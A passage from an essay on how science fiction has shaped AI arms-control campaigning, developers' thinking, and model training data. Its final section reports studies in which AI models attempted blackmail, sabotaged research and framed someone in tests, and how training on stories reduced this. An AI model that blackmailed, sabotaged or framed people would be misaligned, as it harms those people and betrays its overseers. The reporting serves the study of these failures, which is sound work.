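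The campaigners had been nervous about films for years. Journalists were using the Terminator in reports on military robots as early as 2007. In 2009 a group of scientists and philosophers formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and asked established disarmament organisations for help. The organisations refused because they feared people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up fears from Hollywood films. They didn't launch a campaign until April 2013.

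Fiction seems to have slowed these people down, the opposite of what critics of scaremongering would expect. It probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Carpenter counts six years between the first warnings and the campaign, but the committee did not exist for about two of those years, so it could not have asked anyone for help. Disarmament groups also turn down causes for other reasons, such as a lack of money or staff.

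When the organisations finally joined in, they called themselves the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, partly in self-defence. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, explained the choice by citing Tyrion Lannister in *Game of Thrones*, who says that if people call you a name you should wear it as armour. Campaigners used the name with the press and the public, but talked to governments and military lawyers about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

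Carpenter may be slightly too kind to the campaigners. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, insisted that it had said since its first press release that it wasn't talking about the Terminator. But Carpenter cites two pieces Wareham wrote in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Campaigners evidently avoided mentioning films in the conference room but used them elsewhere when one suited their case.

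The argument itself came from the laws of war, which require fighters to be distinguished from civilians. In 2008 Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who later co-founded the committee, objected that autonomous robots could not make that distinction. Stories gave the campaign its name, but they also caused its public relations problem and may have slowed it somewhat.

### *Her*, the Culture and developers' favourite books

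AI developers talk about science fiction much more freely than disarmament campaigners do. Their comments show which stories they like but make it hard to identify anything they built because of one.

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could laugh, sing and hold a natural spoken conversation. Sam Altman posted the single word "her" that day. The year before, he had praised the film *Her* as prophetic about how people would use AI. Scarlett Johansson voices the operating system in the film. A week after the demonstration, she said in a statement that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to be a voice of ChatGPT, that she had refused, and that he had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. She thought one of ChatGPT's voices, Sky, sounded eerily like her own. OpenAI withdrew Sky, but said it had cast another actress before contacting Johansson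 and had never meant to imitate her.

Altman had praised *Her* and made his request to Johansson before the demonstration, so the film was more than a label for a finished product. It very likely influenced how he wanted ChatGPT to come across, and it certainly influenced how he advertised it. Whether it influenced the choice of Sky is still disputed. It is a poor explanation of why ChatGPT talks at all, since Apple's Siri had been answering people aloud since 2011, two years before the film came out.

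Altman's one-word post also left out the film's sad ending. But OpenAI warned in its safety report that August that people might come to rely emotionally on the new model, as the main character does in *Her*.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels have even more admirers in the industry. They are set in a rich and peaceful civilisation that leaves most of its important decisions to hugely intelligent AIs called Minds. Elon Musk named SpaceX's floating landing platforms after spaceships in the novels, including *Just Read the Instructions*. SpaceX took only the names from Banks, since its rockets needed somewhere to land anyway.

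Musk's use of "neural lace" is closer to inspiration. In Banks's novels it is a mesh that grows into the brain and connects it to computers. Musk took up the term in 2016, the year he co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, and argued that people would need something like it to keep up with AI. This is nearly the merger that Kirsch predicts in *Origin*, and Banks may well have helped Musk picture it. But the technology did not begin with Musk. By 2004, researchers had put an experimental implant into a paralysed man's brain, which he used to move a cursor on a screen.

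Dario Amodei of Anthropic ends his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) with Banks's *The Player of Games*. In the novel, a man from the Culture visits a cruel empire that picks its ruler through an elaborate game, and beats the emperor at it. Amodei uses the story to suggest that decent values can win even in a contest designed for ruthless people. The novel illustrates his view well, but his predictions about medicine and poverty don't depend on it.

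Banks could also influence developers by making a world run by AIs seem pleasant, though there would be no anecdote to show it. His Minds are mostly kind to people from the start, and he spends little time on how anyone made them that way, which is the problem AI companies face. His cheerful novels can presumably give engineers a false picture of AI, if gloomy films can give the public one.

Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard took a more systematic approach in *What AI Researchers Read* (2023), interviewing researchers about their reading. Such interviews have the same weakness as asking students whether films influenced them, since nobody knows what these researchers would have built if they had grown up reading other genres. Someone who works on robots is also likely to remember Asimov better than an equally loved book on an unrelated subject. Documents written before a decision,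 such as design notes and pitches to investors, would be better evidence. It would also help to compare companies whose founders love science fiction with companies whose founders don't. If both kinds started building talking assistants at about the same time, the stories can't have made much difference to whether anyone built them.

### Stories as training material

Language models learn from text that includes many stories about murderous computers. Some AI safety writers worry that a model could learn from this text that AIs are supposed to behave badly, and then do so. Gwern Branwen used the idea in a 2022 story about a model that decides it might be Clippy. The forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* lists several writers who have since argued for it in earnest, including one who warned in a title that self-fulfilling data "might be poisoning our AI models". This worry is awkward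 for these writers because their own warnings are also in the training text.

Users' expectations may also affect a model's behavior without any change to its training. Scientific American describes an MIT Media Lab study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile feedback loop, and the chatbot then behaved as they had expected.

After its blackmail experiment, Anthropic tried to use the effect by giving its models better stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had an AI write stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail, but a model trained on them before its ordinary conversation practice behaved better in tests that tempted it to do harm. Training on a larger collection of stories and other documents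 about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Fiction may not have been the most effective training, though. The team also trained a model on conversations in which it gave users thoughtful advice about their ethical dilemmas. After this training, the rate of bad behaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to about 1%. The two experiments had different starting points, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that stories teach a model better than explanations do.

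Kutasov and colleagues also think the model "most likely" learned to expect bad behaviour from AIs through science fiction, though they put much of the blame on gaps in Anthropic's own safety training. Their experiment with good stories doesn't establish that science fiction was responsible, because they didn't remove any bad stories, and good stories could improve behaviour even if bad ones hadn't caused the problem. Leistner (2026) reported the company's explanation for Euronews in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Anthropic's public statement, quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which could include news and safety research as well as novels. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect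 of such text more directly by training small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then had each model choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations, at least one of them based on Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. On the main set of questions, a model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, adding invented documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. The increase from the bad documents did not appear on questions they hadn't been written to match, and after standard further training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The invented documents also mixed science fiction and film plots with research papers, lectures and news articles, so it isn't yet known how much of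 the effect comes from fiction.
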